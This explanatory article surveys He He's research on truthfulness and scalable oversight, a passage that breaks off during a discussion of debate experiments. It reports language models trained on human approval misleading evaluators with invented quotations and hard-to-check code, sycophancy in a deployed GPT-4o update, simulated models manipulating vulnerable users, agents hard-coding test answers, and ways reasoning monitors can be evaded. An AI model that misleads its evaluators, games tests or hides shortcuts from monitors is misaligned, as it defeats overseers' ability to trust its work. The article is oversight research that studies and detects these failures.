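# He He's research on truthfulness and what it implies for scalable oversight

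## Who is He He, and what problem is scalable oversight meant to solve?

He He is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Part of her research is on truthfulness. She studies whether these models track what is true, and whether the people or models that grade their answers can tell if those answers are true. Both questions matter for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge without help.

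### The reviewer with ten minutes

Suppose a company asks a language model for a program that decides whether a year is a leap year, and gives a reviewer ten minutes to check the result. The reviewer tests 2023, 2024 and 2025, gets three right answers and approves the program, so the company records it as correct. But the program only checks whether the year is divisible by four, so it wrongly classifies 2100 as a leap year.

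Ten minutes is a realistic limit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge each program. In a pilot, these students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and kept to simple inputs. The benchmark the problems came from has about 34 tests per problem.

One mistaken approval does limited harm, but the harm can spread when developers train a model on thousands of approvals. They do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant.

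RLHF begins with people rating a model's outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Asking people to rate every output would cost too much, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. Usually, the reward model gives each output a score r, and training adjusts the scores until σ(r(A) − r(B)) matches how often people prefer output A to output B. (The function σ turns any number into a probability.) The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

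Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. R\* measures what the developers want, in this case a correct program. R^human is the judgment of a person with limited time. R^train is the automatic score that replaces that judgment during training. The leap-year program has R\* = 0 and R^human = 1, and a reward model trained on many such judgments will probably score it highly too. Training uses only R^train, so nothing pushes the model to handle the year 2100.

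The gap between "correct" and "looks correct" opens when people give their ratings, since they miss subtle errors and, according to earlier research that Wen and colleagues cite, tend to approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model can add errors of its own. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, a paper He co-wrote, describe three ways this happens:

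- Noise in the ratings can create a pattern that means nothing.
- The data can contain a real regularity that has no bearing on quality.
- The language model can drift, during training, into kinds of output that the reward model has never seen.

A reward model with any of these faults may still look excellent on the data it learned from. The fault matters once another model is trained to maximize the reward. A blind spot that affects one rating in a hundred would barely change the results of a survey, but training will push a model toward it if outputs there earn extra reward. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once someone makes it a target.

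Reward hacking is when a system raises its measured score without doing the intended task any better. In a 2016 example, a boat in a computer game kept circling to hit the same target because each hit earned points. A year later, a model trained to write summaries learned to produce barely readable text that scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap.

Both cases are fairly benign because anyone who watched the boat or read the summaries would notice the problem. Wen and colleagues looked for outputs that are harder to catch because they fool the person as well as the automatic score. They reasoned that if people share the reward model's weaknesses, training could raise both R^train and R^human while leaving R\* unchanged. The leap-year program is such an output, since its flaw is where the reviewer did not look.

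### What scalable oversight proposes

Giving reviewers more time, or hiring better ones, would work for leap years but soon becomes unaffordable for harder material. Wen and colleagues note that R\* typically comes from experts working without a time limit, sometimes several per question, which costs too much for large-scale training. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) argue that good human supervision may be impossible to get once a model's abilities are well beyond human ones. Scalable oversight research looks for supervision that keeps working as tasks become too hard for the people checking them. Three of its set-ups matter most here.

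In debate, two advisers, usually AI models, argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Its proponents hope that recognizing a flaw is easier than finding one. For example, a reviewer who would never have thought of the year 2100 can test it in seconds once a rival adviser brings it up.

In consultancy, one adviser argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to accept it. If the adviser is defending the faulty program, nobody has a reason to mention 2100. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy to see what the second adviser adds.

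Weak-to-strong supervision changes how a model is trained rather than how its work is judged. A weaker supervisor labels examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels in the hope that it ends up more accurate than its supervisor. If the labels are the reviewer's verdicts, the stronger model would have to learn "this program is correct" even though the labels better fit "this program passes three easy tests". It can do that only if it already has some grasp of what a correct program is, so the study of oversight includes the question of what models know about truth.

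### He He's work and stated views

He He earned her doctorate at the University of Maryland, was a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and spent a year working on dialogue systems at Amazon Web Services before joining NYU. She is now an associate professor of computer science and data science, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *He He* page. Her early papers, listed in the computer science bibliography dblp under *He He 0001*, cover topics such as simultaneous translation and negotiation by chatbots. Around 2019 she began to publish on models that reach the right answer by relying on an accidental pattern in a dataset. The reward-gaming paper studies the same weakness when the accidental pattern is in the reward.

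She has belonged to NYU's Alignment Research Group, according to an older biography on the *He He* page of Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote two of the papers discussed below, worked in the same group. She and Bowman co-supervised a doctoral student there, Jacob Pfau, who as of 2022 was trying to demonstrate cases where language models fail to generalize honestly, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau* page.

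He He's most direct statement about long-run risk is on the Future of Life Institute's page about her. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, asked why she cares about AI existential safety. She answered that researchers too often wait until after the fact to study AI's social effects, such as those on elections and polarization, and that "improving human wellbeing" should be the central objective from the start. She did not mention human extinction or loss of control. She also wrote that general or strong AI might need several more paradigm shifts. The statement is undated, but she was still an assistant professor when she wrote it, so it may not reflect what she expects now. Her listed research interests included models that avoid catastrophic failure in unfamiliar situations and text generators "that do not lie".

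Her more recent remarks are mostly about checking the work of AI systems. In June 2025 He wrote on X that slow verification holds back the automation of AI research, because experiments take time to run. That October she became an adviser to Haize Labs, a company that works on evaluating language models, and praised it for taking on "the hard problem of LLM eval and oversight". In March 2026 she published an article about giving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a real research problem and letting it run for hours. She mainly wanted to see how long she could keep it working productively, and the result surprised her.

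She also mentors at MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. On her MATS page, she asks for projects on reward hacking and on monitoring agents (models that carry out long series of actions on their own) when they produce "long and complex trajectories." An earlier MATS page listed scalable oversight among her areas and the RLHF study among her representative papers.

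*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), another paper on that list, shows what she means by monitoring. The paper, with He as last author, looks for reward hacking that doesn't show in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For example, a model might find the answer to a math problem in the problem's ID number, copy it, and still write a plausible derivation. The paper's method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short at successive points and measures how much reward the model would get by answering there. A model that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning to get a high reward, while one that copied the answer gets it almost from the start, so the area under its curve of reward against length is large. TRACE detected hacking better than the strongest monitor that reads the reasoning, by over 65% in mathematics and over 30%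 in coding.

Long agent runs make oversight even harder, because the overseer has to search hours of commands for the one that matters. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which tests AI monitors on this task. It uses full records of agents doing AI research, some with naturally occurring hacks and some with synthetic ones. In one type of hack, an agent repackages stored predictions from earlier methods as a new method. To find such a step, a monitor has to keep track of the context, connect actions that are far apart and understand how the task is graded.

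### Four papers and their authors

Four papers that He co-wrote between 2023 and 2025 deal most directly with truth and the people or models that judge it. She is the only author common to all four and the first author of none. Her position ranges from last of five authors, where computer scientists usually list the senior supervisor, to twelfth of fifteen, so reading the four papers as one person's research program would be a mistake.

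In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) asked how language models distinguish true statements from false ones. Models learn from internet text that mixes facts with plausible falsehoods, all unlabeled, yet earlier studies had been able to tell from a model's internal state whether a statement was true. Nitish Joshi, Abulhair Saparov and He He were at NYU, Javier Rando at ETH Zurich and Najoung Kim at Boston University.

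The 2025 elicitation paper addresses the practical counterpart, whether developers can train a model on labels it generates itself instead of human labels. Ten of its fifteen authors, including Jiaxin Wen (the first author), Ethan Perez and Jan Leike, worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He He was at NYU, and Shi Feng was at George Washington University.

Feng is He's most frequent collaborator in this work and co-wrote three of the four papers. Feng and Bowman worked with He and Jane Pan on *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). In self-refinement, a model revises its output using feedback from a judge that is often the same model. The four asked whether the judge's scores stay in line with those of human readers as the revisions go on. The set-up involves no training, so any reward hacking would have to arise within a single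 conversation. Feng was affiliated with both NYU and George Washington at the time, and only with George Washington by the elicitation paper. Bowman, who was at both NYU and Anthropic, did not co-write the persona or elicitation papers.

The RLHF study brought the two groups together. Wen, then at Tsinghua University, led it. The coauthors were Ruiqi Zhong and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, Minlie Huang of Tsinghua, Akbir Khan and Perez of Anthropic, and Bowman, He and Feng. One of the study's two test beds was QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions on long passages that He and Bowman had helped build in 2022. Earlier researchers had deliberately produced misleading models, using special prompts, tampered training data or rewards designed to be hacked. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary RLHF unintentionally makes a model better at persuading human evaluators to accept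 wrong answers.

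## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead their evaluators?

Wen and colleagues use the term unintended sophistry, or U-Sophistry, for cases where a model learns to mislead its evaluators without its developers intending it. In intended sophistry, researchers deliberately train a model to mislead. One example is the "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Sleeper agents show that misleading models can exist, but U-Sophistry would be more worrying because developers following ordinary practice could produce it without noticing.

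If that happens, the training score (R^train) and human approval (R^human) should rise while correctness (R\*) stays flat. The team therefore needed tasks where they could measure all three.

### The experiment

For reading comprehension, they used QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words). They cut each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to pick one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem.

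The models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, were small even for 2024. Each one first learned to imitate good examples, and that version is the baseline in every comparison.

The team trained against three versions of R^train:

- A task-specific reward model for QuALITY learned from about 8,500 human judgments of answers and the arguments for them.
- A general reward model, also for QuALITY, learned from about 38,700 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people send a prompt to two models and pick the better reply.
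- For APPS, where no large collection of human judgments existed, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The APPS rule imitates the students in the pilot, who wrote only a few easy tests. It correlated with the human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two human evaluators. True correctness correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.49.

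Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. The team sampled 250 questions from each dataset and didn't tell evaluators whether an output came from before or after RLHF. Evaluators gave their confidence that the output was correct, with anything above 50% counted as approval, and were paid more for being right. The team had also screened out ten of the 45 readers and ten of the 20 programmers, for reasons such as blind agreement or carelessness, so those who remained were probably better evaluators than average.

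### More approval, same accuracy

| Setting | Human approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The most direct measure of misleading is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. On QuALITY, it rose from 41% before training to 65% after training with the task-specific reward. The team calculated this rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each question had two options, so both versions had picked the same wrong answer, and only the argument for it had changed.

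An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no judgment is also worse than chance. Approval in that setting rose by only 6 points, much less than the false positive rate did, which suggests that evaluators became more willing to accept wrong answers and less willing to accept right ones.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained, so the rise doesn't come from a few gullible people. Nor did the evaluators put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is the weakest statistically, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

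The evaluators' written comments show that after training, the reading model's arguments were consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the untrained version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it would sometimes start out defending option A and end up defending B. In one case, the trained model argued for a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing.

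In programming, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. The trained model's code also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, and evaluators who couldn't follow the logic relied on tests instead. One of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt.

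A control experiment suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The team trained models on R\* and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose this time, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had under R^train. On QuALITY, the models' arguments became unconvincing because the arguments were not rewarded, and evaluators often chose "unsure".

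The team also tried to catch the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Earlier researchers had used one to detect a sleeper agent's flawed code with a score of 99.3%, where 50% is guessing. On the RLHF model, a similar probe did little better than guessing, even after the team tuned it. Wen and colleagues conclude that methods that work on models deliberately built to deceive may fail on models that learn to mislead by accident. The probe may also have failed for a simpler reason. A sleeper agent writes bad code in response to a trigger, so its activations may differ in a way a probe can detect, while the RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its program was wrong.

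### The failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the training set-up was standard. They wanted to build on the study and first reran its code for QuALITY with the general reward model. They reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, but the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that the original team had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

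Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story, so it could judge only how the argument sounded. The model in training received just the opening of each story, because the code cut the text at a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o judged that about 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough to settle the question, and in those cases the model could only guess and then make its guess sound good.

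The code for the programming task had a milder version of the issue. It cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might by itself encourage dense code that is hard to read.

The critics then gave both models the full stories. To fit the longer text, they switched to a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and they also changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

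The original team replied in a statement that the critics published with another online version of their post. They wrote that they had used flawed rewards deliberately, to study the effects of flawed supervision. They said they had not prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people, and that designing a reward a model can exploit doesn't mean intending the exploitation. They also argued that their setup was realistic, because popular training software commonly truncates text and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article, as earlier debate experiments on QuALITY had done.

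### How much of the result survives

The reply that the setup is realistic is half right. Someone reading at ordinary speed would get through perhaps a fifth of a QuALITY passage in three minutes, so a judge with partial information is realistic. But the study's evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, and the reward model could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. Judges in the debate experiments didn't see the full passage either, but they had a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, an opposing adviser. Training a model on questions it can't answer is also hard to defend. Other developers may do the same by accident, but they would want to fix it.

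The harder problem for Wen and colleagues is that they did not fully disclose their set-up. They called their pipeline standard and contrasted it with earlier studies that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked". A table in their appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, even though that model received part of it, so readers could not have worked out what each model received.

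The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and ran no human study, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also ran a version with the new model and prompts but with the story cut and withheld as before. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as they expected, but the pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, did not appear. This result doesn't fit their claim that the hacking was "entirely due" to the missing information. The newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the change, and nobody has separated their effects. The critics reply that the original finding is fragile either way, which seems fair.

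Wen and colleagues report that correctness rose in the control trained on R\*. If the QuALITY control used the same shortened stories, some learning was possible despite the truncation.

Higher accuracy also doesn't show how convincing the remaining errors are. At 72% accuracy, 28 answers in 100 are still wrong. If evaluators accepted 70% of those, as they did in the original study under the general reward, they would accept about 20 wrong answers per 100, compared with 35 in the original, where about 50 were wrong. In that case, fixing the pipeline would have reduced the harm considerably but left the model just as good at defending its mistakes. Only a new human study could show whether evaluators would still accept wrong answers at that rate.

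The programming result is stronger. It doesn't depend on a missing story, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of it. Its weakness is that the reward was a hand-written rule, so it shows what happens when a model trains against a simulated careless reviewer. Together, the three settings provide good evidence that a model misleads people when it is trained on a reward that includes no check of the facts. The study can't show how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model.

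### User feedback in deployed systems

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in deployed products. They say it happened with user feedback, which they distinguish from the paid annotators' ratings used in standard RLHF.

The best-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but trials with a small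 share of users had gone well, and OpenAI gave those results more weight. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had already said that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is close to the pattern in the Wen study, where approval rose while quality fell, and it happened in a commercial product. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody knows how much the thumbs data contributed. Sycophancy is also a narrower fault than U-Sophistry. A sycophantic model agrees with what the user already believes, while the QuALITY model persuaded people to accept answers they had no prior reason to favor.

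A simulation suggests the problem could get much worse. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. (Carroll is also a critic of the Wen study.) The models reliably learned to manipulate users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behave properly with the rest, so an average over all users would hardly show the change.

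Real users sometimes reward being misled. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations in ordinary use. The ratings covered whole conversations, so they can't show that users would have liked an honest reply less.

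Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts written to elicit harmful answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was harmful. The model was therefore safer than raw thumbs ratings would have been, but it gave little protection.

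### Are paid raters any better?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward makes sycophancy worse. Suppose a user states something false, and before training a model agrees with it in a share p of its replies. If training pushes gently toward higher reward, with strength β, then approximately:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

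With β = 0.5, p = 0.3 and a reward gap of 1, agreement rises from 30% to about 40%. If correcting the false claim gets more reward on average, agreement falls. A model that almost never agrees with the claim has a p near zero, so its agreement rate hardly changes.

For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, public reward models scored replies that agreed with the false claim higher on average than replies that did not. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring of many replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others, as the formula predicts.

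The same formula works for any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it is wrong, so it helps explain part of the QuALITY dispute. A reward model that isn't given the story will give right and wrong answers similar average scores. Because the gap between those averages is close to zero, accuracy should stay flat, while any style of argument that scores well should become more common. This is an inference from the formula, but it matches what both teams saw with the original code.

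Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that sycophancy will be worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They compared Chatbot Arena users with two sets of annotators, measuring how much more often each group chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. Where the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points among Arena users, 3.4 among the crowdworkers behind Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators from five countries.

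That partly supports the critics' distinction. Across all claims, including valid ones, the HH-RLHF crowdworkers favored agreement slightly more than Arena users did (10.6 points against 8.6). Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions matter, and HH-RLHF asked its workers to choose as if they had written the prompts themselves.

The Arena figures also bear directly on the Wen study, whose general reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, a form of user feedback. Chandna and colleagues consider user feedback riskier than annotator feedback, so the one setting they reran already used the riskier kind.

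The main counter-evidence comes from *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which tested three openly documented model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers, so filtering raters' biases out of the preference data would leave most of it in place.

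Still, Yang and colleagues studied models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose preference stage trained directly on pairs of replies, without a separate reward model to exploit. They also measured agreement with the user, while Wen and colleagues measured whether people could catch errors. None of these later studies repeated Wen and colleagues' test, in which human evaluators judged answers of known correctness before and after training. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) is the nearest equivalent, but it uses AI judges instead of people. In that study, training raised the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted from 41.2% to 73.3%, with accuracy unchanged.

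### Measuring more than approval

Developers can't treat a rise in human approval as evidence that a model has improved. Wen and colleagues point out that companies use Chatbot Arena ratings to train, evaluate and advertise models, although many of the voters are anonymous and may spend about a minute on a comparison. Developers who spot-check outputs themselves can be misled by the same arguments. It would be safer to keep a set of questions with known answers and report the false positive rate alongside the approval rate, before and after training. In the Wen study, approval under the task-specific reward rose by a modest 6 points, which a developer might well have taken for progress without checking the false positive rate.

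Correcting the reward is harder. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false claims that would stop training from increasing such agreement. Applying it requires a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because agreement is often implicit, and they warn that training could exploit the detector's mistakes. Penalizing wrong answers that convince evaluators would require a detector of wrong answers, and a developer who had a reliable one could train on correctness instead.

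The other option is to change what evaluators see. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people judged AI answers, half of which were wrong. Showing them the model's reasoning or its explanation made them accept more answers as correct. Wrong answers made up the smallest share of accepted answers when people saw points both for and against each answer.

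## Can AI judges or debate make up for weak human evaluation?

When people miss errors, developers can have another model do the judging, or have two models argue in front of the judge. AI judges cost less than human judges and aren't limited by time as people are, but they can share the weaknesses of the model they grade. Debate has helped human judges in several experiments, mostly when they could check the evidence, but it has helped AI judges less reliably.

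### One model as author and judge

Pan and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which the judge and the author are the same model. They began with 23 personal essays people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, the model first acted as judge, scoring the essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and then as author, rewriting it. Researchers call it in-context reward hacking when scores in such a loop drift away from quality without any change to the model's weights.

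The team suspected that a shared history makes the problem worse, so they showed each role either one or three earlier rounds. That gave four combinations and 92 essay sequences for each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also hired 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric. Three annotators graded each essay, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence. Finally, the team added an "offline" judge, which was the same model grading one essay at a time, with no influence on the rewriting.

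With GPT-3.5, the humans and the judge in the conversation gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Human and judge scores both kept rising only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric.

The gap appeared when the author and judge saw the same history, even a single round, and it was wider with three rounds. When they saw different amounts of history, the gap was not statistically significant, but it may still have existed, since each combination had only 23 essays. GPT-4 showed less of the problem, and the human scores for its later drafts were rising.

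Pan and colleagues think that the author and judge rely on the same faulty shortcuts, so the edits move toward essays that both misjudge. But the offline judge had the same weights and did not misjudge the essays in the same way, so the shared history must also contribute. The team never paired two different models, which would have helped to separate the effects of shared weights and shared history. They also studied only one task, with subjective scores and two models from 2023. Still, the offline result suggests an easy precaution, which is to have the final draft graded by a judge that hasn't seen the earlier ones.

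### Judges that make the same mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that another precaution, using a different model as the judge, may not be enough because different models often make the same mistakes.

To show this, they needed a measure of similarity that allows for chance. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Even if their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. The basic measure is how far they exceed that:

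similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and including the models' confidence in each option.

They then had nine models judge other models' written answers without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

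Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the models are now old. But *SLMJury* (2026) found that shared mistakes limited the benefit of combining newer, small judges. The best jury of three reached 89.61% accuracy, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the jury makes.

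Similarity between models also affects weak-to-strong supervision. Goel and colleagues tested 12 pairs of models and found that the stronger model gained more from the weaker one's labels on tasks where the two made different errors. Part of the gain came from information in the weaker model that the stronger one lacked.

### Checks that don't depend on a judge's opinion

Software tests avoid some of these problems because they run the program instead of relying on an impression of it, but they can be incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but the researchers held back a second set that combined those features, as real use would.

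Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but often did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program length. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and extra rounds of revision didn't reliably help.

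As in the essay study, the agents revised their work against a score while their weights stayed fixed. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad because an agent that tried and failed to make the features work together would also leave a gap. Either way, a developer who saw only the visible tests would overestimate the program.

TRACE, which He He co-developed, is a method for detecting shortcuts in how a model reached its answer. It measures how early in its written reasoning the model could already have earned the reward. Wang and colleagues use the same model's average before reinforcement learning as the threshold for what counts as suspiciously early. He He and Rico Angell, also at NYU, advised the project equally.

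The team compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most hacks and raises few false alarms. In one experiment with a small model, TRACE scored close to a perfect 1.0 in mathematics, while the monitor leveled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also helped find a flaw that the researchers had planted in the training data. When they grouped the answers by TRACE score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, it identified the flaw. It missed the flaw when they grouped the answers by the monitor's verdicts.

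One advantage of TRACE for scalable oversight is that the monitor doesn't have to grow with the model it checks. But TRACE only works on tasks that need extended reasoning, and its threshold will be too lenient if the model was already cheating before training. Wang and colleagues also expect that a model trained to get a low TRACE score would learn to hide its shortcuts. Because the method detects answers reached with too little reasoning, a model that reasons at length toward a wrong but persuasive answer could pass.

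### Would an opponent have caught the made-up quotations?

In the RLHF study by Wen and colleagues, the reading model chose an answer and defended it, and nobody argued the other side. That resembles consultancy, so the study does not test debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

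A debate opponent might well have helped the evaluator. When the trained model invented quotations about open-access publishing, the evaluator had three minutes to search a long passage. A second model with access to the passage could have pointed out at once that the quotations weren't there. This is an inference, since Wen and colleagues ran no debates and He He did not write any of the debate papers discussed here.

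The early evidence was discouraging. It came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset also used in the RLHF study. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument for each of two answers, which did not make them more accurate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the group added a round of counter-arguments by professional writers and gave judges up to five minutes with the passage for each decision. Judges who saw only excerpts and the passage did about as well as those who also read the arguments.

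Michael and colleagues changed the set-up so that judges never saw the passage and had to rely on the debaters' arguments and on short quotations that the software had verified. Most of the debaters came from NYU's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden passage and the verified quotations but used language models as debaters.

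| Study | Debaters | Judges | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | People | People | 74.8% | not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

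Access to the passage probably explains much of the difference between the first row and the later successes. Debaters can help a judge who can't read the passage just by finding the relevant lines, but a judge who can read it needs help with reasoning, which is harder to give.

Consultancy with GPT-4 looks fairly safe in the third row only because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it did so, judges chose the wrong answer 13% of the time, compared with 40% when human consultants did. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with human consultants, a dishonest consultant had withheld evidence and there was no opponent to reveal it.

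Khan and colleagues made models more persuasive by generating many versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made judges less accurate when they heard from a single consultant, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the debater with the correct answer gained more from the selection. The consultancy result fits the RLHF study, in which training for approval made a lone model better at defending wrong answers. But the debate result depended on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell.

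### What newer debate experiments add

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) tested debate without a hidden text. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, read an exchange between AI advisers, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it at about 50%. This gain overstates the benefit of debate because the debate group began below 50%, so people who merely lost confidence in a false belief and started guessing would also have improved.

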